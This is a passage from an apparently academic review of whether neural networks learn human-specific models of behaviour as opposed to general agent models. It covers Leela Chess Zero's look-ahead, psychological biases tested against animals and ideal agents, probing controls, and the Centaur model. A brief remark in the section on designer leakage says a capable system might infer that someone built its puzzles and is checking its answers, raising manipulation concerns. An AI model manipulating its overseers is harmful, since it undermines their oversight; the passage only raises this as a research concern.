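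In the middle of the network, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding the first move's target and the altered square, patching even the most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

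They deliberately picked difficult positions, so these figures don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, partly addressed this with 609 puzzles in which Leela does not clearly favor either of two good moves. Disrupting the later part of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it compares them. Cruz also found signs that Leela looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though those for the seventh were faint. Leela's responses vary with the pattern of captures and with whether the position leads to checkmate, and Cruz could not rule out that it uses sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

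The results on the opponent's moves are the most interesting for general agent modeling. The player makes the odd-numbered moves and the opponent makes the even-numbered ones. Probes can read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but when a reply lands on a square that the player's moves don't use, patching that square has no significant direct effect on Leela's choice. Jenner and colleagues had found the same and suggested that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. The information may also be spread over many squares, in which case patching one square at a time would miss it.

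There is good evidence that Leela uses its own plan, and weaker evidence that it represents the opponent's. Even clear evidence about the opponent's plan would not show that Leela can represent an opponent with a different goal, such as a quick draw. A chess opponent always wants to win, so the network could predict replies by running its own planner for the other side.

### Learning from records of search

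The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches, not by playing. The earlier version had explored many lines of play before choosing each move. Doing some of this looking ahead internally would help a network give the same answer at once.

Other researchers have trained networks on the steps of a search as well as its result. In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues trained Searchformer to reproduce the steps that A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, takes through mazes and Sokoban levels. That year, in Stream of Search, Gandhi and colleagues trained a language model on written-out attempts to reach a target number by arithmetic, including the dead ends. To predict the next step, a network has to keep track of the goal and the options already tried. But much of this information is in the text it has just read or written,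 so it needs to hold less of the plan in its activations than Leela does. This makes good performance on these tasks weaker evidence of an internal plan.

Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network on the histories of agents as they learn tasks by trial and error, from their first attempts to competent play. The network predicts each agent's next action. Because the tasks vary, it can predict better if it infers from past rewards what the agent has discovered about its task so far. On a new task, the network acts on its own predictions and improves over repeated attempts without any change to its weights.

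This makes an agent's own plan harder to distinguish from its model of another agent's plan, because the same computation predicts the learner in the record and chooses the network's moves. Searchformer and Stream of Search also blur this distinction. The main results of all three projects concern how well the networks solve problems, and provide much less evidence about whether the networks represent a goal separately.

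### Animals

So far every agent has been a program, and most of them were built or trained to maximise a reward. Animals would be a harder and more useful test, because nobody specified their goals. A network trained to predict the movements of tagged wolves or migrating birds would predict better if it inferred that an animal was returning to its young or looking for water. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested using ToMnet to look for unknown structure in the behaviour of natural populations, as a kind of "machine anthropology", but their experiments used only artificial agents.

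Checking what such a network had learned would be difficult. As Doering and colleagues note, real records of behaviour come without labels for beliefs and desires, so researchers cannot easily distinguish a network that infers a mental state from one that has learned something correlated with it. For example, a probe that separates hungry animals from thirsty ones may be detecting the time of day. Experiments could help. Researchers could move a food source while some animals are watching and others are away. If the network then predicts that only the absent animals will return to the old site, it has passed a false-belief test on real animals.

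### What leaks in through the designers

Removing human data from training does not remove every trace of people. Overcooked-AI is set in a kitchen, with soup and onions. ToMnet's walls and objects were placed at random, but Rabinowitz and colleagues made objects swap out of sight because psychologists test children that way. Kumar and Garrabrant's point in *Thoughts on Human Models*, that a task can carry traces of its designers, applies even to abstract puzzles, especially those adapted to represent a human problem.

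How much a network can learn about people without human data depends on how its environment is made. If a program generates every level from random numbers, all the information about people in the training data has to come through that program, the rewards and the choice of agents. A short program can't carry much information, and most of what it does carry concerns the rules of the game. Sokoban levels, for instance, are evidence that somebody likes puzzles with solutions, but not of whether that person would try a jammed door handle twice. AlphaZero could have developed the human-like chess concepts that researchers have found in it without any information about people, since two players of the same game may need the same ideas.

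A richer world can leak far more information about people, even if a program arranges it. The ready-made furniture in a virtual house reflects how tall people are and how many of them eat together, and recorded voices would reveal much more. Researchers also introduce their own preferences if they keep the trained networks whose behaviour looks natural to them.

In a simple generated world, leakage is probably too small to explain an ability to predict human peculiarities. If a network trained there had that ability, the first thing to check would be whether human data had got in by another route. The small leakage is less reassuring for someone who worries about manipulation, because manipulation may not require human-specific knowledge. A capable system might infer from its puzzles alone that somebody designed them and is checking the answers.

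## Which behaviours are distinctively human

Networks can learn about goals and plans without observing people, so a good prediction about a person doesn't show that a network knows anything about people in particular. Researchers need behaviours that a network could predict only with such knowledge. These behaviours, called human signatures, are regular patterns in what people do that nobody would expect from an ideal agent or from other limited agents. The obvious candidates are the human errors that psychologists have spent decades documenting.

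A behaviour has to pass three tests to count as distinctively human. It fails the first if an ideal agent with unlimited computation would also do it, because a general agent model already predicts it. It fails the second if any agent with limited computation would do it, because a general agent model with a limit on its planner predicts it. It fails the third if pigeons or monkeys do it, because a network could have learned it from animals. Failing a test is more informative than passing one, because a pass may only mean that nobody has studied the right animal or built the right program.

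### A coin toss that people refuse

The best-known candidates come from prospect theory, a description of how people choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it its current form. People judge each outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point, usually what they have now. The value of an outcome is then

v = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v = −λ × x^0.88 for a loss of x, with λ = 2.25

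The exponent makes each additional euro count for less than the one before. The multiplier λ represents loss aversion by making losses count for more than equal gains. These parameter values are now standard far outside psychology, and *An Extended FMEA Model Based on Cumulative Prospect Theory* applies them to the risks of railway trains.

The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. *QALYs without bias?*, which uses prospect theory to correct measurements of how people value their health, gives Tversky and Kahneman's formula:

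w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Estimates of γ are usually between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, a person treats a 1% chance as if it were 3.8% and a 99% chance as if it were 95%. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so a graph of the weights is shaped like a reversed S.

Suppose someone offers a person a single toss of a fair coin. Heads wins 150 euros and tails loses 100, so the toss is worth 25 euros on average. In prospect theory, the gain has a value of about 82. The loss has a value of about −129, because 100^0.88 is 57.5 and λ multiplies it by 2.25. Both outcomes have a weight of 0.46, so the person refuses the toss because its total value is 0.46 × (82 − 129), or about −22.

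Noise can't explain this refusal. If an agent values money at face value, the noisy-rationality formula predicts that it will accept the toss more than half the time at any β above zero. Lowering β moves that rate closer to half but never below it, so it can't reproduce the behaviour of a person who refuses nine times out of ten.

An ideal agent might also refuse this toss, because it can't afford to lose. If the value of money to an agent grows with the logarithm of its total wealth, it will refuse when it owns less than 300 euros and accept when it owns more. Under this assumption, a person's refusal is evidence of loss aversion only if they own more than 300 euros.

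The prediction also depends on how loss-averse people are. With the other parameters unchanged, prospect theory predicts a refusal only if λ is above 1.43. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102, which is lower than 2.25 but still high enough to predict a refusal. But Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) also cites an earlier analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart of 17 studies of financial lotteries with gains and losses, the kind most like this coin toss. Their estimate was 1.31, at which the theory predicts acceptance, so a network that predicts acceptance may still model people accurately.

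### Monkeys with tokens

Loss aversion may not be limited to people. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* describes an experiment in which capuchins traded tokens for pieces of apple. One trader showed the monkey one piece and half the time added another. The other showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys chose the first trader in 71% of trades. They evidently judged what they received against what they had first seen, as people judge outcomes against a reference point.

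To find out whether losses weighed more than gains, the researchers compared the first market with a second, in which both traders always gave one piece but one showed one piece and the other showed two. The monkeys chose the trader who showed one, and so took nothing away, in 79% of trades. A certain loss was the only difference between these traders, whereas in the first market a 50% chance of a gain and a 50% chance of a loss both favoured the same trader. If the certain loss has more effect than the two 50% chances combined, a loss must matter more than a gain. This argument depends on a difference of only eight percentage points among five monkeys.

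Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) disputed the claim that capuchins are loss-averse. They ran three experiments with monkeys and humans, and attributed the capuchins' choices to differences in how long each option delayed the food. On this account, the capuchins' apparent loss aversion would be a dislike of waiting.

Other evidence suggests that monkeys do treat gains and losses differently. *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* reports on two rhesus monkeys that could win or lose tokens. Offered one token for certain or an even chance of two, they preferred the certain one. When the same amounts were losses, they preferred to gamble. People show the same pattern, and the review *Nonhuman gamblers* concludes that other animals apparently do too. The monkeys' choices are evidence that they use a reference point, but don't show that losses weigh more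 than gains. Two monkeys are a very small sample, but anyone who claims the pattern is distinctively human still has to provide evidence for that.

People often like a product more when they know it is expensive. In the four experiments of *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, capuchins learned the prices of different ices, gelatins and cereals but didn't come to prefer the expensive ones. This result would be more useful for separating human-specific modeling from general agent modeling if an ideal agent also failed to show the effect. However, an ideal agent might also prefer the expensive brand, because a high price in a shop is some evidence of quality, and capuchins have no shops from which to learn this.

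### Waiting for a larger reward

People often take a small reward now when they could have had a larger one later. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* compares two formulas for the value V of a reward of size A after a delay D:

Exponential: V = A × e^(−kD)

Hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kD)

In both formulas, k sets how steeply value falls with delay, but only the hyperbolic formula allows a preference to reverse when the same delay is added to both rewards. With that formula and k at 1 per day, a person prefers 10 euros today to 15 tomorrow, because 15 euros tomorrow are worth only 7.50. If both are ten days further off, the 15 euros are worth 1.25 and the 10 euros 0.91, so the person prefers the 15 euros. Real choices do reverse in this way, which favours the hyperbolic formula.

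Economists have often treated these reversals as a sign of irrationality, but pigeons are far more impatient than people, so the distinctively human trait here, if there is one, is patience. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) cites an estimate that food loses 75% of its value to a pigeon in the first second of delay. In the hyperbolic formula, k is then 3 per second, so food ten seconds away is worth about 3% of food now. In experiments where waiting brought three times as much food, rats waited 20% of the time and pigeons 3%. People in a comparable task chose the option with the higher long-term rate 61% of the time.

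Some of the impatience may come from how laboratory tasks present the choice. Carter and colleagues gave students a choice between 25 cents soon and 50 cents later. In another version, students first received 25 cents and then decided whether to stay for another 25 or start a new round, much as an animal decides whether to leave a berry bush. Their decisions came closer to earning the most per minute in the second version. Blue jays had shown the same improvement in earlier experiments, so people and jays share both the error and one of the conditions that reduce it.

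An ideal agent may even discount hyperbolically. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, studied an agent that earns as much reward per unit of time as it can. Suppose a reward r takes a time t to obtain, and the agent then spends a time T earning nothing before its next opportunity. Its rate of reward is r / (t + T). An immediate reward s would give it a rate of s / T. The two are equally good when

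s = r / (1 + t/T)

This is the hyperbolic formula with k equal to 1/T. If the agent could earn something elsewhere in the meantime, it gives that up by waiting, and the formula gains another term. Sutlief and colleagues think that people and animals both sometimes choose suboptimally because they give too little weight to the time spent outside the option they are considering. This shared mistake wouldn't distinguish people from animals either.

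People discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, and this looked more likely to be distinctively human. According to *When is it worth waiting for?* (2015), apparently only humans do so consistently, and most studies of other animals had found no such effect. But the same study found that the quantity of food affects how long capuchins will wait, and Sutlief and colleagues derive the effect from reward-rate maximisation. Comparisons between species are also hard to interpret because, as *Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats* points out, experimenters often ask people about hypothetical sums of money but give animals food. When people receive real primary rewards, their choices look more like those of other primates.

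### Thinking a few steps ahead

Other candidates concern how people reason about each other. Suppose everyone in a room picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. In a level-k model, a level-0 player picks at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22. Players who reason without limit, and expect the same of everyone else, pick 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 study of this game, the average first choice was about 37, and many people picked numbers near 33 and 22.

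Camerer, Ho and Chong made the model more realistic in 2004 with what they called a cognitive hierarchy. Here players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A value of about 1.5 fits many games. It puts 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the rest higher up. A level-2 player now picks 27, because some of the others may be choosing at random.

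An ideal agent playing against people wouldn't pick 0. If it expected an average of 37, it would pick about 25, so we can't tell from a single choice how deeply a player can reason. Any program that stops after a fixed number of steps also has a level, so the human part of the pattern is the mixture of levels, summarised by τ. Animal evidence is sparse, but Martin and colleagues reported in 2014 that chimpanzees came closer than people to the game-theoretic equilibrium in a simple competitive game. The chimpanzees may have learned to do so over many rounds, which doesn't require reasoning about an opponent's reasoning.

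In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) measured how far ahead people plan their own moves in a game where players try to place four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The researchers fitted a model that explores the most promising moves first, drops moves that look much worse than the best one, and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. The model predicted people's moves, response times and eye movements. According to the model, better players plan further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on phones.

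Limited search depth fails the second filter, because every real program has to stop searching somewhere. The specific things a player overlooks might pass, since two players who search equally far can still miss different things. To predict which threats a beginner will miss, a network must represent more than the fact that the beginner is limited. The way chess errors change with skill might pass for the same reason.

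### Forgetting what others can't see

People also tend to assume that others know what they know, which is called the curse of knowledge. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, participants tapped the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and guessed how often listeners would recognise them. They guessed 50%, but listeners recognised only 2.5%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and did not allow for listeners hearing only the taps.

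In the director task, which Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000, a participant moves objects around a set of shelves on instructions from a "director" on the other side. Some compartments are closed at the back, so the director can't see into them. When the director asks for the small candle, the smallest candle may be in a closed compartment, so the director must mean another one. Adults know this, but they often look at the hidden candle first, and some reach for it. Critics have argued that the task mainly tests attention, since a participant has to ignore an object that fits the words exactly.

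An ideal agent wouldn't assume that others know what it knows, but a limited one might, because starting from its own knowledge and correcting later takes less work than modeling the other's knowledge separately. ToMnet, which was trained only on artificial agents, made a similar error when it predicted that agents would react slightly to swaps they couldn't see. This may only reflect an imprecise estimate of how far the agents could see. But a researcher who found the same pattern in a language model could easily mistake it for something the model had learned from people.

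### Errors that save effort

A general theory predicts many of these overlaps. Resource rationality is the idea that apparently irrational behaviour often makes the best use of limited time and computation. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives a formal version. Of all the rules of thumb that a given brain can carry out, the agent should use the one with the highest value of

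expected utility of the result − expected cost of computing it

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives examples of human behaviours that limited time could explain. Acting from habit avoids lengthy planning when time is short. People may overestimate how likely extreme events are because they have time to imagine only a few possibilities, and it is useful to include the ones that matter most.

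Prospect theory can partly be derived this way too. *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, by Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, studies an agent that compares gambles with some unavoidable noise. Without noise, its best policy is to multiply each amount by its probability and choose the larger product. With noise, the agent does better if it first compresses the amounts and probabilities, so that differences between small values become larger relative to differences between big ones. Compression makes the agent misrank some gambles, but it also widens the gap between the options in many close comparisons, which makes noise less likely to reverse them. The agent gains more than it loses.

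Compression alone doesn't produce the reversed S of human probability weighting, so Juechems and colleagues also had to assume that the agent prefers predictable outcomes. With that assumption, the agent overweights probabilities below about 0.3 and underweights those above it, as people do. They argue that animals value predictability too, so the assumption needn't be specific to humans. The derivation covers only gains, so it doesn't explain loss aversion. It also depends on the kind of noise.

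Some biases don't require a limit on computation. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) describes an agent that maximises its expected discounted utility while learning how often a risky option turns out badly. By the time it stops experimenting, it overestimates the probability of unlikely bad outcomes. After a few early accidents, the agent sensibly avoids the option, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. A person who gives up on a good restaurant after one bad meal may be doing the same.

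A theorist who is free to choose the penalty on computation can make almost any error look rational, which weakens these derivations. They are more convincing when they predict something new. In two experiments by Juechems and colleagues, people adapted as predicted when the researchers changed how uncertain the outcomes were. The formula also leaves room for human-specific knowledge, because it refers to a particular brain. Many agents may save effort in the same way, but how much they save depends on how demanding computation is for them.

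### A cautious chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network looks several moves ahead, is a good test of whether a systematic bias must come from people, because it learns from games against itself and has no human games to imitate. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) nevertheless found, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, that the engine is biased against bold moves.

Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them to study. In 87.3%, the solution involves a sacrifice, where the player gives up material for a later advantage. In 68.3%, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures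 nor gives check.

The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could read the third move of the winning line from its activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles it solved. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that estimates who is winning rated the position after the correct move more highly. The training objective didn't cause the failures. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move.

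To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers changed the activations in a late layer to reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore answers the network had already found, and it may make the network less cautious in general. The researchers used another engine's definitions of safety and threat, and they haven't worked out how the network implements its caution.

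Leela, like many club players, is reluctant to give up a piece. It probably learned that sacrifices usually fail, and applied this in the rare positions where they win. Nobody has shown that it has human loss aversion, which involves judging outcomes against a reference point and weighing losses about twice as much as gains. A test that only checked whether a player avoids sacrifices could not distinguish Leela from a loss-averse person.

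A bias is not distinctively human just because it is systematic, since pigeons have systematic biases too. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, the birds could choose a gamble that paid off less often than the alternative. When coloured signals announced the result in advance, they came to prefer the gamble and earned only 51 food rewards on average, compared with 92 without the signals. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, hungry pigeons preferred a shorter wait for food to a higher chance of getting it, even though this brought them less food. The preference disappeared when the researchers fed them.

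### What passes the filters

| Behaviour | Would an ideal agent do it? | Would other limited agents do it? | Do other animals do it? | What may still be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Only if it can't afford the loss | Perhaps; Leela avoids sacrifices | Capuchins may, but critics disagree | A λ of about 2 |
| Probability weighting | Sometimes, for rare bad outcomes | Yes, with noise and a preference for certainty | Little direct evidence | The reversed S, crossing at about 0.3 |
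| Steep discounting | Yes, if it maximises its reward rate | Yes | Yes, and far more steeply | Relative patience, and more of it for large rewards |
| Shallow reasoning about others | Only as a reply to shallow players | Yes | Unclear | An average of about 1.5 steps |
| Limited planning depth | No | Yes | Almost certainly | What players overlook, and how this changes with skill |
| Projecting one's own knowledge | No | Probably | Unclear | When people do it, and how strongly |

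None of these behaviours passes all three filters in its general form. What remains is particular parameter values and mistakes, mostly in the last column. Customs are easier to defend as distinctively human. For example, waiting behind two strangers makes sense only to someone who knows about queues, and no limit on computation would produce it. But a network could learn this custom from a few videos without learning much else about people, so the parameter values are still useful.

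A single value is weak evidence, because many agents could have a λ near 2 by chance. A profile of several patterns should be stronger evidence. If one in five non-human limited agents falls within the human range on any given pattern, and the patterns are independent, one in 3,125 of these agents will match people on five patterns. If all five patterns come from the same underlying limit, the figure stays at one in five. The real figure is probably in between. In the work of Juechems and colleagues, a single source of noise distorts both amounts and probabilities, so finding both distortions is hardly better evidence than finding one. A useful profile would combine patterns with different causes, such as loss aversion, the mixture of reasoning levels and the errors people make in the director task.

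The range of behaviour counted as human also has to reflect how much people vary. Published averages for loss aversion (λ) run from 1.31 to 2.25, and the same student can look impatient in one task and sensible in another. A range wide enough to include this variation will also include many nonhuman agents. Researchers can narrow it by fixing the task and measuring people, animals and programs on the same choices.

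A profile of several behavioural patterns, each with its typical human value, is therefore likely to distinguish humans from other agents better than any single pattern. This has not been shown, as the studies described here each measured one or two patterns, usually in one species. Turning a profile into probes also requires examples in which a person and another agent face the same choice and choose differently.

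## Probing a network for knowledge of those behaviours

The simplest probe would predict a person's next action from a network's activations. It would be a poor test of human-specific knowledge, because people mostly act sensibly and a general agent model predicts sensible behaviour. For example, if a door is jammed, a probe that predicts "goes round through the garden" would be right about a person, a dog or a game character.

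Accounting for human biases only slightly improves predictions of which gamble most people will choose. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, and trained neural networks constrained by different theories of choice. A network limited to expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, predicted the majority's choice in 81.4% of problems. A network that could also distort probabilities, as prospect theory does, reached 82.3%, and one without constraints reached 84.8%. A probe for the majority's choice could therefore score about 80% on a network that contains nothing about human biases. A purely general model would do somewhat worse than 81.4%, because the expected-utility network learned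 its value function from people.

### Measuring what the general model misses

A better target is the human residual, the part of human behaviour that the best available general agent model fails to predict. Researchers begin with situations in which they expect people and the model to diverge, such as the coin toss that wins 150 euros or loses 100. If β is 0.02 per euro and the agent values money at face value, the noisy-rationality formula predicts that it will accept with a probability of 0.62. Suppose that only 30% of people accept. The residual is then

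0.30 − 0.62 = −0.32

The researchers compute this number for thousands of problems. They should give the general model every limit that other agents also have, such as noise and a short search. Otherwise, the residual will include errors that any limited agent makes.

Peterson and colleagues found that how much people valued one gamble depended on what the other offered. Standard theories did worst on pairs where one gamble was better in every outcome and on pairs that set a likely loss against high uncertainty, which suggests looking for large residuals there.

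Small residuals may just be noise, since some of these problems had answers from only 15 people. If half of all people would accept a gamble, the share who accept it in a sample of 15 can easily be off by 13 percentage points. To check for noise, researchers can split the participants into two groups and measure how well one group's residuals predict the other's, which also gives a rough limit on how well a probe can be expected to predict them.

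Next, the researchers run the network on each problem, record its activations, fit a linear probe to predict the residual on some of the problems, and test it on the rest. It helps to run every gamble twice, once with a person as the chooser and once with a program that maximises its winnings. If the probe gives −0.32 both times, it may be detecting a property of the gamble, or the network may be using its model of people for every agent.

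The last step is to apply the probe, without retraining, to a different task with the same signature. For example, loss aversion is also a common explanation of why people ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for it, so a loss-aversion probe can be tested on mug pricing. A probe that has only learned to detect minus signs will fail this test.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gives a reason to insist on this step. In the study, 12 language models chose between standard and premium products. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the text presented the purchase as a treat. The theory being tested is that people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when a purchase is presented that way. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes. The study measured the models' own choices,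 not their predictions about people, but a probe could likewise match human behaviour in one task for reasons that don't carry over to another.

### Is the knowledge in the network or in the probe?

Researchers fit a probe's weights to human data, so the knowledge of people could be in the probe rather than in the network. One control is to train the same probe on the raw inputs, here the amounts and probabilities. If it does just as well, the network has added nothing. Another is to train it on an untrained copy of the network, because even random weights combine the inputs in ways that a probe can use. A third is to shuffle the labels, which shows how much the probe can memorise.

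Hewitt and Liang developed a version of this last control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For their control task, they assigned each word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

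| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe did almost as well on random tags. Using the control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

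*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this control task because its best solution is pure memorisation. In the task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, unlike in real language. Gambles raise a related difficulty, because if most problems with a possible loss have negative residuals, a probe that merely detects losses will easily beat a control with labels shuffled across all problems. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could similarly have scored well by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes still beat it. The equivalent control for gambles would shuffle residuals only among problems with similar losses.

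A network can pass all of these controls without having learned anything from human choices. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small language model on a million equations of the kind needed to compare gambles. They then fitted a regression, much like a linear probe, to predict people's choices between gambles from the model's activations.

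| Predictor | Variation in people's choices explained |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on arithmetic | 70.8% |
| Untrained copy of that network | 21.0% |
| Activations of Llama 3 70B, reading a description in words | 66.2% |
| Answers of Llama 3 70B | 14.2% |
| Expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Network trained on human choices | 82.7% |

The arithmetic network explains more than half of the variation in the human data that expected value does not explain, about 50 points more than its untrained copy. The network probably supplies useful combinations of amounts and probabilities, and the regression learns from the human data how people respond to them.

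A probe for the biases themselves could mislead in the same way. Zhu and colleagues gave the numbers in the equations realistic frequencies, taken from British bank accounts and from English phrases about probability. The network's representations of amounts and probabilities then curved much as prospect theory's formulas do, with γ at 0.58 and λ at 1.4. With evenly spread numbers, the curves were less like people's, though the network still explained 69.3% of the variation in choices. A researcher who found such curves in a chatbot could easily attribute them to its training on text about people. A residual probe therefore also needs a comparison with a network trained on similar problems without data on human choices.

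Each part of the procedure has been tried, but nobody appears to have published the whole procedure. The closest research is on networks that predict human behaviour, and it mostly measures the networks' outputs.

### Centaur and its critics

The best-known network of this kind is Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset that describes 160 psychology experiments in words and records 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They kept Llama's weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total. The training score counted only predictions of participants' responses.

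A tenth of the participants were held back for testing. On the usual measure of prediction error, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people well in a game with three options, although it had trained only on versions with two options or with more than three.

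Centaur's extra training also taught it the format of the experiments and how any sensible player responds to rewards, so its lead over Llama does not measure human-specific knowledge. A result from a set of economic games looks more specific. Participants had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent. When Centaur took the participants' role, it predicted the person's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues took this to confirm that Centaur fails to predict nonhuman behaviour. But the human participants showed the same pattern, and Centaur's task is to imitate them, so it may have correctly predicted their mistakes.

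Much of the criticism concerns whether Centaur is a model of the human mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. They expect that it could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that people never show, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. They also say that the published Centaur paper already claimed less than the preprint. Their objection is strong against Centaur as a theory of thought, but it matters less for detecting human-specific knowledge, which a network can have without working like a human mind.

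In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on a game of two successive choices that is central to the Centaur paper. These models had no special training on the game, only retrieved text about its structure, but they came close to Centaur's fit to human choices, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. They also found that, although Centaur's activations predict players' brain activity better than Llama's do, models without the extra training can match Centaur on this measure. Good predictions in this game evidently don't require training on participants' choices, though they may still depend on knowledge of people learned from ordinary text.

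Others suspected that Centaur relies on shortcuts. In 2025, Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, reported that Centaur keeps most of its accuracy when the prompt contains only a participant's earlier choices, or when the prompt omits the instructions. If people tend to repeat their choices, a network can be accurate by predicting that they will do so again.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, answered this with a broader test. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompts in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When vague phrases such as "some points" replaced what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models fell slightly below chance. They did worse still when given only the earlier choices. Some of this drop may be due to the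 strange wording, which was not in the training data. Even so, the drop is hard to explain if the models mainly copy past choices. The test can't separate general knowledge of agents from knowledge specific to humans, since a general agent model also needs information about what is at stake.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 models they trained on Psych-101 beat the best model without that training, although that model was also one of the two largest in the study. Much of what networks learn from Psych-101 may therefore concern those experiments and not people in general, which is a reason to take transfer tests seriously.

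### Language models expect people to be rational

Most language models get no special training on psychology experiments, but their training data includes an enormous amount of text by and about people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five of them to predict people's choices in the problems that Peterson's group had collected. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices was only 0.61, and it fell to 0.48 when GPT-4o answered without reasoning first. When the researchers asked it about monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

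People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, the models ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each one showed a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, which itself closely followed a rational model. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's and at 0.74 with that of the best rational model. GPT-4o may have learned something about how people interpret choices, which would also be human-specific knowledge, though not knowledge of how people choose.

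A weakness of the gambling study is that its prompts described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that took this literally would predict maximising choices regardless of what it had learned about people.

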